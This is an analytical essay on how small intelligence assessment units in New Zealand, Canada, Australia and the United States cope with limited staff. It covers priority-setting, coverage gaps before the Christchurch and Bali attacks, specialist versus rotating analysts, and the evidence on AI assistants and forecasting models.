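# Resource constraints and analytic quality in small intelligence assessment units

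## What a small assessment unit does

An intelligence assessment unit is a government team that reads information others have gathered about foreign events and security threats, and tells ministers and officials what it means. It produces all-source judgements, which are conclusions that weigh every kind of available information, secret or not. Many of these units are small for what governments ask of them. In 2016, New Zealand's unit had about 30 staff to cover subjects ranging from terrorism to the economies of other countries.

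Teams that evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) models work under similar limits. These teams, in governments, non-profits and universities, judge what the models can do and what risks they carry. They depend on developers for access to the models, internal records and staff, and for enough time with each. Practices that intelligence units have tried over decades may help these teams, if the evidence for those practices is sound.

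### Who collects, who assesses, who advises

Governments divide intelligence work among three kinds of officials. Collectors obtain secret information, for example from human sources, intercepted communications or satellites. Assessors interpret it alongside everything else the government knows. Policy officials recommend what to do. If a friendly foreign government were at risk of falling within weeks, a collector might report that a general had privately promised to support the opposition. An assessor would judge how likely the government was to fall and who would replace it. A policy official would recommend whether to send embassy staff's families home.

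One argument for keeping assessment separate from collection is that an agency that has spent years developing a source has reason to think well of that source's reports. In June 2024, a security official told the Foreign Interference Commission, a Canadian public inquiry, that sources and methods are expensive, hard won and easy to lose, according to the commission's *Interview Summary*. An assessor has no source to defend and can compare a source's report with an embassy message that contradicts it.

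Policy officials who have argued for a course of action have a stake in the facts that support it. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet houses the National Assessments Bureau (NAB) and sums up its job as "assessments, not advice". *The National Assessments Bureau* (2016), the department's factsheet on the bill that first wrote the bureau's role into law, argues that independent assessment gives ministers a check on the rest of the system. But a unit with no contact with policy will write papers that nobody needs. New Zealand addressed this by making the director accountable to the department's chief executive for running the bureau, but directly to the prime minister for the content of its assessments.

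Other countries separate assessment from policy advice differently. Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat (IAS) developed within the Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister and cabinet. Its officials told the inquiry in 2024 that its work was policy-neutral and that another secretariat gave policy advice. According to the Privy Council Office's *National Security and Intelligence*, a National Security Council Secretariat now produces the assessments, and its head serves as Canada's Head of Assessment. That secretariat also manages the agenda of a cabinet committee and advises on policy considerations.

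Australian law barred ministers from dictating the conclusions of the Office of National Assessments (ONA). In 2018 the government turned ONA into the larger Office of National Intelligence, which also coordinates Australia's other intelligence agencies. Britain's Assessments Staff, in the Cabinet Office, drafts papers for the Joint Intelligence Committee, where agency heads and senior policy officials agree on the text.

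The US State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) sits inside a policy department, and its first customer is the Secretary of State. Its independence therefore depends a good deal on habit and on whoever leads it. In written answers published as the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Department of State Intelligence and Research Mission and Resources* (2026), the nominee to head the bureau called protecting that independence a core responsibility. The answer is good evidence that the norm exists, but almost any nominee would say the same, so it is weak evidence that the norm is followed. David Abramson, an INR analyst for 20 years, resigned in 2025 partly because he no longer trusted the leadership to protect the bureau's independence. In *How the Secretary of State Degraded his Own Intelligence Agency* (2026), he describes a fear that superiors might alter conclusions to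 suit policy, but he gives no case of this inside INR.

### What the analysts read

Four kinds of material reach an analyst's desk. Suppose two neighbouring states have begun to move troops towards their common border.

- **Diplomatic reporting** is what embassies and officials send home about what they have seen and heard abroad. Here, an ambassador recounts a lunch at which a deputy foreign minister promised that talks would restart on Monday.
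- **Policy sources** are the papers, meetings and contacts that show what one's own government or an ally intends to do. A defence ministry note records that an ally is about to send a warship to the area.
- **Secret intelligence** comes from the collectors. An intercept catches an order to move fuel and field hospitals forward.
- **Public information** includes news, academic work and anything else open to all. A local newspaper prints photographs of reservists boarding trains.

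The fuel order looks like preparation for war, and the lunch looks like delay. The warship may explain both, and an analyst who didn't know about it could misread the other three items.

Much of a small country's secret material is partner intelligence, meaning reports or finished assessments from an allied government. The units described here all belong to the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Their heads of assessment meet every year, and Canadian analysts talk to their counterparts daily. NAB is responsible for working out what allied reports mean for New Zealand. The question of how far a small unit can judge such material for itself became pressing in 2002 and 2003, over Iraq's supposed weapons.

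A team that collects no intelligence itself knows only what others pass to it, and they sometimes leave it out. The Canadian inquiry found an email chain showing that IAS was not on the distribution list for a report by the Canadian Security Intelligence Service, the domestic security agency. IAS had drafted its own paper without that report, and obtained it only later. The nominee told the Senate Intelligence Committee that outdated or limited information technology and increasingly complex rules on who may see what had hampered access across the American agencies, and had affected INR in "particularly acute ways". INR can press for diplomatic reporting to fill a gap, but American intelligence agencies cannot order diplomats to report on a subject.

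### What they write

The shortest products go out the same day. During a crisis, NAB's director issues brief situational reports, which may go to the group of officials handling New Zealand's response. IAS has published a daily brief of three or four items drawn from raw intelligence, a weekly one for the prime minister, and profiles of foreign leaders. It also makes single-sheet graphics, which it calls placemats, that each summarise a whole subject. One from April 2023 listed the risks of AI, and officials told the inquiry that it drew significant interest from recipients. Ministers and their staff also often get their intelligence from spoken briefings.

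A full assessment, at the other end of the range, may take weeks and usually passes through a committee. In New Zealand, the National Assessments Committee has considered and issued the longer strategic papers. Canada's version is called the National Intelligence Assessment. INR contributes to the American equivalent, the National Intelligence Estimate, which the agencies write jointly, and to the President's Daily Brief.

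A full assessment normally opens with its key judgements, the few conclusions a busy minister will read even if he reads nothing else. A good assessment distinguishes likelihood from analytic confidence. Likelihood is how probable the unit thinks an event or claim is. Analytic confidence is how well founded the unit thinks its own judgement is, given the evidence and the work done. On the border crisis, a unit might judge war within the month unlikely, but with low confidence because the judgement rests on one intercept and a conversation over lunch. When agencies write an assessment together, an agency that disagrees can record a dissent, often in a footnote or text box.

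### How small the units are

Public staffing figures are incomplete and seldom comparable. INR's are the most complete. The State Department's *Congressional Budget Justification Appendix 1* (2024) breaks down the bureau's 380 positions for the 2023 fiscal year by office. Eight regional and thematic "offices of analysis" have 134 of them. South Asia has eight, and Africa has 13 for several dozen countries. Another five offices, with 120 positions, do research on economics, cyber affairs, weapons and military matters, geography and global issues, and foreign public opinion. The remaining 126 positions are for the leadership, the watch office, outreach, dealings with the collectors, computer networks and administration. Since even the analytic offices need managers and support staff, the number of people who write assessments must be below 254.

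About two-thirds of INR's $83.5 million in 2023 went to salaries. The total was less than a thousandth of the $99.6 billion that the United States spent on intelligence that year, according to figures in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Resources*. The drop to 369 positions in the 2025 request is mostly due to transfers between accounts, as the department moved 15 technology posts to a separate security account and brought four others back. Later figures look far smaller because the State Department's *Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) lists most salaries under a central account. The requested increase for 2027 is partly for the security of classified networks, so it does not necessarily mean that INR plans to hire analysts.

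Canada's Privy Council Office created its intelligence assessment secretariat in 1993 with what it could take over from the foreign ministry, which had employed about 35 intelligence analysts. An account published by Borealis Threat and Risk, a Canadian security consultancy, describes the secretariat as much smaller than that.

| Unit and date | Total staff | Analysts | Budget | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
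| NAB, soon after March 2010 | 30 (establishment) | – | NZ$3.5 million | Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet |
| NAB, August 2016 | About 30 | Most of the staff | – | Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet |
| IAS, 1993 | – | Well below 35 | – | Borealis Threat and Risk |
| INR, fiscal 2023 | 380 positions | 134 positions in offices of analysis; 254 with other research offices | US$83.5 million | State Department |
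| INR, fiscal 2025 (request) | 369 positions | 135 positions in offices of analysis; 256 with other research offices | US$81.3 million | State Department |
| INR, fiscal 2026 (estimate) | – | – | US$13.2 million without central salaries, plus US$30.4 million for security | State Department |
| INR, fiscal 2027 (request) | – | – | US$20.5 million without central salaries, plus US$50.3 million for security | State Department |

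Both NAB and INR have probably changed since their last full headcounts. NAB's parent department finished reviewing its spending and consulted staff on a reorganisation, which it planned to carry out early in the 2025/26 financial year, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Annual Report 2024/25* (2025). In July 2025 the State Department laid off about 1,350 people, including senior INR analysts, as the Kyiv Independent reported in *US State Department fires senior Russia and Ukraine analysts in recent layoffs* (2025). In May 2026 the Senate committee was still waiting for the department to explain how the cuts had affected INR's staffing.

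### Worse judgements, or fewer and narrower ones

A unit that is short of people may go on covering everything, in which case each analyst has less time to read, nobody checks the draft properly, and the judgements get worse. Or it may drop subjects and write less, and the remaining papers may be as good as before. A unit that keeps covering everything needs better methods or fewer tasks, while one that drops subjects needs to know which gaps it can accept.

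"Worse" has a fairly exact meaning when a judgement includes a probability. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about 70 percent of the things a well-calibrated unit calls 70 percent likely should happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that do not. Measuring either requires a record of past judgements and their outcomes, which a count of papers cannot replace.

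Counts of published reports are hard to interpret, as New Zealand's figures on terrorism show. A royal commission on the March 2019 attack on mosques in Christchurch found that NAB published just under 400 formal assessments on terrorism and violent extremism between 2010 and 2018, about 44 a year. For 2021 to 2025, the bureau counted 119 reports covering those subjects, about 24 a year, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Official Information Act request relating to documents regarding terrorism and violent extremism* (2026). The two counts may not use the same definition, and demand for papers on terrorism may also have changed. The difference is hard to explain by staffing alone, because the person who requested the figures, citing the commission, described the earlier, more productive years as a time of particularly low staffing.

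The commission criticised what those 400 papers left out. It found an absence of strategic analysis across the counter-terrorism effort. NAB had looked mostly abroad, under an agreed split with the Combined Threat Assessment Group, a separate team that assesses terrorist threats. New Zealand also had no coordinated assessment programme that might have exposed the gap. This narrow coverage came at least partly from how the agencies had divided the work, and more analysts writing on the same subjects would not have fixed it.

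Coverage can be thin even in a much larger unit such as INR. Each analyst there is responsible for a portfolio of countries or subjects. One post in the State Department's *Intelligence Research Specialist Job in Washington, DC* covers global health, water security and wildlife trafficking. Abramson writes that no two INR portfolios overlap and that the bureau cannot bring in spare people from elsewhere in a crisis. He counts six colleagues dismissed in July 2025, five of them senior analysts with an average of 15 years' experience. One was the only INR analyst on relations between the United States and Russia, though the bureau kept other people working on Russia and Ukraine.

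Abramson argues that the cuts damaged quality as well as coverage, since those who stayed had more work and less experience to draw on. He was in a position to see this and may well be right. But he left soon after the dismissals, writes as an open critic of the people who ordered them, and identifies no judgement that was worse as a result. The loss of coverage is much easier to document because a portfolio lost its only expert.

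## Deciding what to cover with too few analysts

Before anyone drafts an assessment, someone has to decide which countries and subjects will have an analyst. Ministers can complain about a bad paper, but when no analyst covers a subject, years may pass before anyone asks why there are no papers on it.

### How governments set priorities

Small units mostly rely on standing portfolios, which keep someone reading about a country even when little is happening there. Ministers and departments add requirements, the questions they want intelligence to answer. A cabinet committee may also approve a list of national priorities for all the agencies.

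Canada's system shows how such a list turns into instructions. According to the Privy Council Office's *Canadian Intelligence Prioritization Processes, Background, and Analytic Aids* (2021), a guide for officials, every two years the cabinet approves broad, unranked priorities such as terrorism. Departments then submit more than 200 forms, using each to argue for a specific requirement. Officials condense these into 14 charts, and a committee of senior officials sorts the requirements into four tiers.

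To suggest a tier, officials score each requirement from 1 to 10 on three scales:

- **Need for Canada's own intelligence.** The guide's invented example is the maple syrup trade, which would score high because allies have little reason to cover it.
- **Importance to Canadian interests.** A 10 means that the issue affects the safety or welfare of Canadians every day.
- **Likelihood that the issue will affect those interests.** The guide borrows an example from the intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal. During the Cold War a Soviet nuclear attack was unlikely and the fall of another Italian government was likely, but the attack ranked higher because it would have done far more damage.

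The committee uses the scores as one input to its decision. Officials must also ask whether a new requirement is worth taking people off an old one, since a top tier that keeps growing soon becomes useless for setting priorities.

The likelihood scale can underrate threats that nobody has studied, because officials have little basis for scoring them as likely. A low score then makes it harder to justify assigning an analyst, so the threat stays unstudied. The guide partly guards against this by telling officials to examine how threats might change over the next two years before they set priorities, but it also lets them pick the topics for that exercise from the existing list.

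Australia used a similar system when Philip Flood, a retired diplomat who had once run ONA, reviewed its foreign intelligence agencies. Flood (2004), in *Report of the Inquiry into Australian Intelligence Agencies*, found that a cabinet committee reset the priorities about every 18 months and that officials met monthly to turn them into detailed instructions for collectors. He thought this worked well, but wanted ministers to reset the priorities every year so that they could respond to shortcomings sooner. The armed forces' separate list was no longer used, so collectors had to choose between military and civilian needs themselves.

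Lists like these guide collectors more closely than they guide assessors, who tend to follow their readers' interests. The Royal Commission of Inquiry into the Attack on Christchurch Mosques found that from February 2013, NAB increasingly wrote about what its customers asked for, and that the customer was usually the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade. One person told the commission that an assessment nobody wants to read has no value. That rule is sensible for most papers, but it fails for threats that readers don't yet know about, because they won't think to ask about them.

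### Thin cover, deep cover and a crisis

A hypothetical unit has 20 analysts who each work 220 days a year, or 4,400 days in total. Reading, briefing and administration take up half of those days, leaving 2,200 for writing. The unit covers 70 small portfolios, such as a single country or the arms trade, so each analyst holds three or four.

The writing time, spread evenly, comes to about 31 days per portfolio per year, enough for one full assessment and a few short notes. The manager could instead give 100 days each to the 14 most important portfolios, but the other 56 would get about 14 days each. In 14 days, an analyst can update a leader's profile and write a note after an election, but will struggle to write anything that questions the unit's existing view of the country.

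Suppose a coup in a nearby island state occupies five analysts for three months. Together they hold 18 portfolios, including the state in crisis, so the other 17 have no analyst.

| Analyst moved | Work on the crisis | Portfolios left unwatched |
|---|---|---|
| Pacific politics | The coup itself | Two neighbouring island states; regional fisheries |
| Pacific economies | Aid, banks and fuel supplies | Three small island economies |
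| Southeast Asia | Reactions in the region | Four Southeast Asian countries |
| Military affairs | Risks to an evacuation | Foreign navies; arms sales; peacekeeping |
| Terrorism and crime | Militias and their weapons | Domestic extremism; foreign fighters; people smuggling; drug trafficking |

The crisis uses 275 working days, about 6 percent of the year's total, but it leaves nearly a quarter of the portfolios without a reader for three months, including those covering two neighbouring states where the unrest could spread. The unit's annual figures might not show a problem, since a crisis team writes many short reports.

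The manager could share the 17 portfolios among the 15 analysts who remain. Writing time for that quarter would fall from nearly eight days per portfolio to six, assuming that any analyst can pick up any subject, which is seldom true. A less time-consuming option is to have someone scan the news on each unwatched portfolio for half an hour a week. That would take eight and a half hours a week, little more than one person's working day. This wouldn't be enough to write a sound assessment, but whoever did the scanning would probably notice if a second government started to become unstable.

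Everyday demand can crowd out deeper work even without a crisis. In 1978, ONA's first year, its 53 staff produced about 140 reports, including 13 National Assessments, its formal papers with the longest outlook. In 2002–03 ONA had funding for 74 staff, 39 of them analysts, and produced 908 reports, including 333 biographical notes but only two National Assessments. Flood found that readers liked ONA's short, readable papers, though several wanted more long-range work. A new office's first year may not be typical, but a shortage of people cannot easily explain why National Assessments nearly disappeared while the staff grew by 40 percent.

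### Where the gaps came from

Solomon Islands is the case closest to the invented crisis. In June 2000 an ethnic militia, helped by part of the police, put the prime minister under house arrest and took control of the government. Flood reviewed the papers that ONA and the Defence Intelligence Organisation (DIO), which writes assessments for the Australian military, had produced beforehand. Both agencies had described the country's decline accurately, but neither had predicted the coup, and their papers did little more than follow events.

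Flood put this down partly to competing demands. Australian agencies were still heavily occupied with East Timor, and those working on the South Pacific also had to deal with a coup in Fiji that May. Coverage improved after June 2000. In July 2002 an ONA National Assessment contained the agency's clearest statement yet that Australia might have to send forces, a year before Australia led an armed mission to the islands.

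This is fairly good evidence of a gap caused by staffing, but DIO did consider a coup in late May 2000 and dismissed it as unlikely, so the problem there was a wrong judgement rather than a lack of attention. More analysts might have challenged that judgement, though nothing in Flood's account shows that they would have. It is also easier to be appropriately pessimistic about a country after it has had a coup.

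The Bali bombings of October 2002, which killed 202 people, exposed a gap in Australian analysis even though Australia had plenty of people who knew Indonesia well. They had long believed that Islam there was distinctive and mostly moderate, and that its radicals mattered mainly for Indonesia's own politics. Jemaah Islamiyah, the Southeast Asian Islamist network responsible, was little known by that name until Singapore arrested 13 suspected members in December 2001. Flood found no sign that any Australian agency had specific warning of the attack. He criticised the agencies' understanding of the threat, concluding that decades of accumulated knowledge had slowed analysts down.

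The two agencies' responses to the Singapore arrests suggest that staffing was not the main problem. ONA, the smaller agency, quickly revised its view and by late 2002 consistently judged the regional terrorist threat to be high. DIO assigned extra resources to the subject but still judged the network's capability to be limited. It had also kept its work on global terrorism largely separate from its work on Southeast Asian extremism, so the people best placed to question the old view of Indonesia were working on something else.

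New Zealand's gap before the Christchurch attack is harder to attribute to one cause, because staffing, priorities and assumptions all contributed. Five years earlier, Bushnell and Wilson (2014), in *Review of the agencies in the core New Zealand Intelligence Community (NZIC)*, had found that the government's intelligence priorities were poorly defined and that the agencies were trying to match the coverage of much larger allies with a fraction of the resources. Many teams were too small to function sensibly, and some work depended on a single person. The reviewers suggested that the agencies might have to stop doing some things. Their published summary covers about 550 staff across NAB and two collection agencies, so it does not show how much of this applied to NAB.

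NAB had 21 analyst posts for much of its existence and rarely filled them all, partly because security clearances took so long. The royal commission heard that in 2015 staffing had fallen below a credible minimum. The Combined Threat Assessment Group, which was supposed to cover domestic terrorism, usually had five to seven analysts. Most of its substantive work on New Zealand dealt with security for visiting dignitaries.

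None of NAB's nearly 400 papers on terrorism and violent extremism was solely about domestic terrorism. Domestic papers take longer because more agencies have to contribute, but a unit that wrote so many papers could have found time for one. The commission attributed the omission to an unwritten division of work between NAB and the threat assessment group, and to NAB's focus on what its customers wanted. A 2013 NAB paper on Europe's far right was about trade, investment and immigration. NAB first commented on the far-right terrorist threat in New Zealand in September 2018, in an annex.

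A short-lived arrangement from the same period supports the view that priorities mattered more than staff numbers. In 2014 the National Assessments Committee, which NAB's director chaired, published two police assessments of domestic extremism. One examined threats other than Islamist extremism. It put the chance of an extremist act at 25 to 50 percent and warned that an attacker could buy firearms with little risk of discovery. The committee obtained both assessments from another agency without adding to NAB's staff. That year the government replaced the committee with one that paid little attention to planning joint assessments.

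Assumptions then made the gap harder to see. In 2015 the threat assessment group named Islamist extremism as the primary terrorist threat. As far as the commission could tell, the group had not compared it with other threats, though readers could reasonably have assumed that it had. Andrew Kibblewhite, who had headed NAB's parent department, said that officials had thought of the far right as a small iceberg and had not looked beneath the surface. The senior officials who oversaw the system relied on advice from experts, who were not raising the far right as a particular risk.

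A shortage of people had a clearer effect at the New Zealand Security Intelligence Service, which collects intelligence and investigates threats. In June 2014 it had the equivalent of 4.5 full-time staff investigating terrorism. In 2016 it made building a baseline picture of emerging terrorist threats one of its top three goals, but it postponed the work until May 2018, when it judged that it had enough people. It had not finished the work on the far right when the Christchurch attack happened. The royal commission accepted that the delay was a considered decision, but the service had not explicitly told the two responsible oversight bodies that it was leaving a risk unexamined in the meantime.

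The Royal Commission of Inquiry into the Attack on Christchurch Mosques, in its *Consolidated findings* (2020), called the agencies' concentration on Islamist extremism inappropriate because it was not based on an informed assessment of other threats. This is a narrower criticism than saying the agencies picked the wrong threat. The commission also concluded that this concentration was not why the attacker went undetected. Its account may be incomplete. Rogers (2026), in *Are Royal Commissions of Inquiry fit for purpose?*, argues that Chris Wilson and Michal Dziwulski, who wrote a book on the attack with very limited resources, uncovered a great deal that the commission's report had not disclosed.

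More money for the intelligence agencies did not automatically reach the people who write assessments. McBeth's *NZ intelligence agencies get tick of approval* reported that after the 2014 review the government gave the agencies NZ$179 million over four years and expected their staff to grow by half between 2016 and 2020. The plan would have raised the number of strategic assessment analysts from 21 to 34, but by July 2019 NAB had three more and was recruiting another four, because its department had moved the money to other work.

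Beatie and Dangerfield's *Follow-up Review for the New Zealand Intelligence Community (NZIC)* (2018) nevertheless found the agencies much improved and "clearly on the right path". That judgement was well founded for management, technology and recruitment. The review also described a programme to serve customers better, which had begun with the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade. The ministry was already NAB's main customer, so serving it better would have done little to improve coverage of domestic extremism. The review came out seven months before the attack, and it shows that an agency can become better run while a serious gap in coverage remains.

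### Ways to stretch a small team

Using **partners' finished analysis** is the quickest way to cover more subjects. New Zealand's threat assessment group received large numbers of allied assessments, which it could pass on faster than it could write its own about threats at home. Canada's scoring can give a subject lower priority if allies cover it well.

A small unit that relies on partners inherits their gaps. In the last quarter of 2018, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency received 7,526 partner reports on terrorism and violent extremism, and none was about right-wing extremism, according to the royal commission. This was partly because several allied governments treated the far right as a police matter, so their intelligence agencies had no legal mandate to collect on it. Analysts could easily have taken the lack of reports as reassurance. Before relying on a partner, a unit should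 find out whether the partner covers the subject. It also has to judge whether the partner's conclusions are right, a problem Australia faced over Iraq.

Secondments bring in people from other agencies, along with their contacts and access to their agencies' systems. Most of the threat assessment group's staff were secondees. The commission heard that this exposed the group to staff turnover and a loss of institutional memory, and some agencies did not replace staff who left. The security service eventually supplied six people, but the group's overall capacity in 2019 was no better than in 2012. Police officers on secondment could have read the police assessments of far-right groups, but the group does not appear to have used them as a basis for its own.

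**Outside experts** cost much less than permanent staff, and Flood recommended that ONA make greater use of them. They help most when they know something the unit does not, and add little if the unit consults only those it already agrees with. On Jemaah Islamiyah, many outside specialists on Southeast Asia shared the analysts' view of Indonesian Islam and made the same mistake.

Non-specialists can also provide useful outside knowledge. At a meeting with a senior New Zealand police officer in March 2017, a Muslim speaker talked about the rise of neo-Nazis and the fear of an attack, according to the speaker's notes. Officials tended not to take minutes at such meetings. Using this kind of knowledge would have taken very little effort, but someone had to write it down and send it to an analyst.

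Openly dropping subjects frees the most time but also annoys the most people. NAB's customers were reluctant to accept fewer foreign policy papers in exchange for more on national security, even though the unit could have managed the total. Faced with such reluctance, a manager may find it easier to keep every portfolio officially and let some become outdated without saying so.

The Privy Council Office guide describes a better approach. Agencies are expected to report which requirements have lost staff, why, and how this affects their customers, and the cabinet receives an account of the gaps and trade-offs at least once a year. This makes the people overseeing the agencies responsible for the risk. Had New Zealand's security service reported its two-year delay to the oversight board in this way, the board could have accepted the risk, found more money or asked the police to fill in. The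 board might still have chosen badly, since it also saw the far right as a minor problem, but it would have had the chance to choose. Telling readers that a particular paper's coverage is thin belongs in the drafting stage.

### AI tools

Government pilots of AI assistants have shown encouraging time savings, but their effect on quality is much less clear. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (UK Government Digital Service, 2025) reports on a three-month trial that gave 20,000 civil servants an AI assistant for emails, documents and meetings. Users said it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. In the hypothetical unit of 20 analysts, that would be about 250 working days a year, which is slightly more than one analyst's working year and nearly as much time as the crisis took.

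These were people's own estimates, and saving minutes on emails does not necessarily improve assessments. Britain's Department for Business and Trade ran a smaller trial of the same assistant and published its evaluation in 2025. Its staff also reported saving time, but the evaluators found no robust evidence that this had made them more productive. Both trials took place in late 2024, and current models are far more capable, so the results are a better guide to how hard the benefit is to measure than to how large it is now.

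Forecasting comparisons come closer to what an assessment unit does. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) compared AI models with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. It scored both on the squared gap between their stated probabilities and what happened, adjusted for question difficulty, so a lower score is better. The superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model 0.101. The models had been improving steadily, and the institute projected that they would match the superforecasters around November 2026.

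A unit with 31 writing days per portfolio should take that seriously, because few of its analysts are superforecasters. A model could produce a rough probability for each of hundreds of questions and flag any that moved sharply. But these tests begin with a well-defined question that someone has already written. In New Zealand, nobody at NAB had made the threat from the domestic far right a question for sustained work, and better forecasts on the existing questions would not have closed that gap.

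Neither the pilots nor the forecasting comparison tested whether a model can research and write a full assessment. A unit can test this by giving a model assignments that its analysts recently completed, then asking an experienced colleague to grade both sets of papers without knowing who wrote which.

Besides accuracy and style, the grader should check whether the model reuses existing ideas, settles for its first attempt or misses the key finding in a pile of reports. An analyst with those habits would have been a poor choice for the Indonesia desk in 2001, when the job was to notice that the established view no longer fitted. Models also tend to favour their own output, which is a reason not to let a model choose between its own draft and an analyst's.

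A unit that wants help with secret reports also needs a model it can run on a classified network, and that model may be older than the best ones on public sale. On present evidence, the safest use is work that an analyst can check quickly, such as translating local news, summarising long public documents or scanning the 17 portfolios that a crisis has left unwatched. A false alarm from such a scan takes a few minutes to dismiss, but a missed warning could do much more harm, so an analyst should also read a sample of what the tool did not flag.

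## Specialists, rotation and the size of the team

After a unit has chosen its subjects, it still has to decide how to staff them. It can keep specialists on one subject for decades or rotate generalists between subjects every two or three years. It can hire career analysts or take people on secondment. It can also assign each subject to one expert or have two people share it.

| Arrangement | Gain | Risk | How failure shows |
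|---|---|---|---|
| Long-serving specialists | Languages, contacts and memory of earlier crises | Attachment to an old view; difficulty switching subjects | Analysts keep treating new evidence as an exception to last year's judgement |
| Rotating generalists | Fresh questions; people who can move in a crisis | Shallow knowledge; constant retraining | Drafts repeat what embassies and partners have already written |
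| Career analysts | Continuity and practised judgement | Distance from the decisions that readers face | Accurate papers arrive after the decision |
| Secondees | Recent field or policy experience; contacts in the home department | Short stays; loyalty to that department | Posts stand empty between loans; drafts go easy on the home department |
| One expert per subject | The widest coverage for the money | No substitute and no informed critic | Questions wait until the analyst gets back |
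| Overlapping pairs | Cover for absence; a colleague who can challenge a draft | Fewer subjects, or less time on each | Other subjects go stale; the pair always agree |

### Long service and rotation

INR is the usual example of a unit built on long service. In early 2005, Justin Rood reported in the Washington Monthly that its analysts had an average tenure of 15 years, against about five at the CIA, where people tended to change subjects to win promotion. Vox later reported that analysts spent about 14 years on a subject at INR and two to three at the CIA. Ellen McCarthy, who ran INR for two years, told a podcast by Janes, a defence intelligence company, that its analysts stayed in a portfolio for 17 years on average. These figures may not all measure the same thing, since time in the bureau can be longer than time on one country, but both comparisons with the CIA show a large gap.

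Turnover deprives a small team of working time and experience. If the hypothetical unit's 20 analysts each stay for 15 years, one or two leave in a typical year; if they each stay for three, nearly seven do. Suppose each post then stands empty for six months while the newcomer waits for a security clearance. The unit would lose about 3 percent of its working time to vacancies with 15-year stays and about 17 percent with three-year stays. With the shorter stays, about a third of its analysts would also be in their first year on the subject.

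Carl Ford, a former head of INR who had also worked at the CIA, told the Washington Monthly that the difference was between one experienced person and 25 inexperienced ones reading the same material. The magazine's best example was John Evans, a senior analyst on INR's Russia desk. As a diplomat in Leningrad in the early 1990s, he had dealt regularly with the mayor's deputy, Vladimir Putin, and had learned more about him than most analysts could have from files.

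But Evans was a Foreign Service officer, one of the diplomats who rotate through INR between postings. They made up about a third of its staff at the time. His example is as much evidence for the value of recent experience abroad as for the value of long service at a desk. Former officials also told the magazine that diplomats who had worked alongside CIA officers in embassies knew how human intelligence was gathered, and therefore when to doubt it. INR combined long-serving civil servants with rotating diplomats, and its record does not show how much each group contributed.

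Specialists are harder to move when priorities change. *State Intel Too Independent* (Hess, 2006) reports that the House intelligence committee worried INR's staff were too entrenched to follow the State Department's shift in attention to Iran that year. The committee's report raised this as a possible problem, and Hess gives no case of INR failing to adjust. The concern is still reasonable, because someone who has spent 15 years on the Balkans does not become an Iran expert in a few months. Long experience can also slow analysts' recognition of a new threat, as the Bali bombings showed in the case of Australian analysts who had decades of experience with Indonesia.

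A unit that wants specialists to stay also has to promote them without taking them off their subject. Michael Vance, the nominee to head INR, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that he would examine whether the bureau's promotion system rewarded expertise well enough. He suggested that additional senior posts for analysts might help keep them. He also favoured short embassy assignments, which would give desk analysts some of the recent experience that rotating diplomats bring.

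### Borrowing staff

Justice Robert Hope, whose royal commission led to the creation of Australia's ONA, proposed in 1977 that most of its assessment staff come on secondment from departments, the armed forces and other agencies. Nobody was to own a post or represent a department. By January 2004, only eight of its 33 analysts in post were secondees, while 17 were permanent employees, six were on contracts and two were consultants.

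Flood found no sign that secondees to ONA defended their home departments' views, which is the obvious risk of using them. ONA did have difficulty getting good secondees, because agencies were reluctant to release them and ambitious officials had reason to refuse. The public service increasingly wanted managers, and ONA had so few layers that its analysts managed nobody. Two or three years there could therefore hurt an official's chances of promotion, even if it made them a better analyst.

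ONA could not easily train its own replacements either. It had few tasks suitable for a beginner, and Flood judged that running its own graduate programme would cost too much. So it had to find experienced people in universities or in the same departments that were reluctant to lend them. Flood called for more outside experts, including some on short contracts to write a single paper. ONA had given such contracts to only five people since 2000.

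### One expert deep

In most of its subjects, ONA had only one person with real expertise. Flood called it unacceptable that the government might not get an important assessment because one analyst was away. Relying on one person also made it hard to keep that person's knowledge up to date. Sending the only Pacific analyst to the region for three months would have improved later papers on the Pacific, but it would have left nobody in Canberra able to write the ones needed in the meantime.

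Language skills were just as concentrated. With 39 analyst posts, ONA covered 13 languages, mostly to a high standard, which was impressive for its size. One member of staff knew six of them and another knew four. If both had left, ONA would have lost five languages, a risk that a manager could not have seen from the total alone.

In the hypothetical unit, each analyst works 220 of about 260 weekdays, so there is roughly a 15 percent chance that the only expert on a subject is away when a question arrives on a random weekday. If a second person knows the subject and takes leave at unrelated times, the chance that both are away is about 2 percent. In practice it would be higher, because colleagues tend to take their holidays in the same weeks.

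Full pairing would halve the number of subjects that 20 people could cover. A less time-consuming option is to give every portfolio a named backup who spends four days a year reading the main papers and meeting the lead analyst's contacts. For 70 portfolios this takes 280 days, about an eighth of the unit's writing time. The backup could answer a minister's first questions and would know whom to call, but could not replace a specialist in a long crisis. It would make sense to start with the subjects where a delay would do the most harm.

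A backup can also challenge a draft before it goes out. Flood found that ONA's staff had too little time to question one another's sources and assumptions, even though its culture of debate was strong. A colleague who doesn't know the country can spot a gap in the argument, but is unlikely to know, for example, that a general quoted in the draft has lost his command.

### The case for staying small

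A small unit can produce careful work partly because so few people handle it. Each of ONA's analytic branches had three to seven staff, including a head who still spent most of his time on analysis. The director-general and his deputy read every paper before publication, and one editor checked every draft. Flood said this arrangement helped keep quality uniformly high. Many of ONA's readers feared that its work would suffer if it grew much larger.

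INR's defenders make a similar case. Drafts there pass through few layers of clearance, and analysts work in the same building as the policymakers they write for. McCarthy told Janes that "small is good" and that analysts stayed so long partly because they sat near their readers. She also said INR supplied more articles per head for the President's Daily Brief than the CIA or the Defense Intelligence Agency did. That is evidence of productivity rather than accuracy. Tom Fingar, who led INR in 2005, told the Washington Monthly that he would not know what to do with a budget increase of more than 10 percent.

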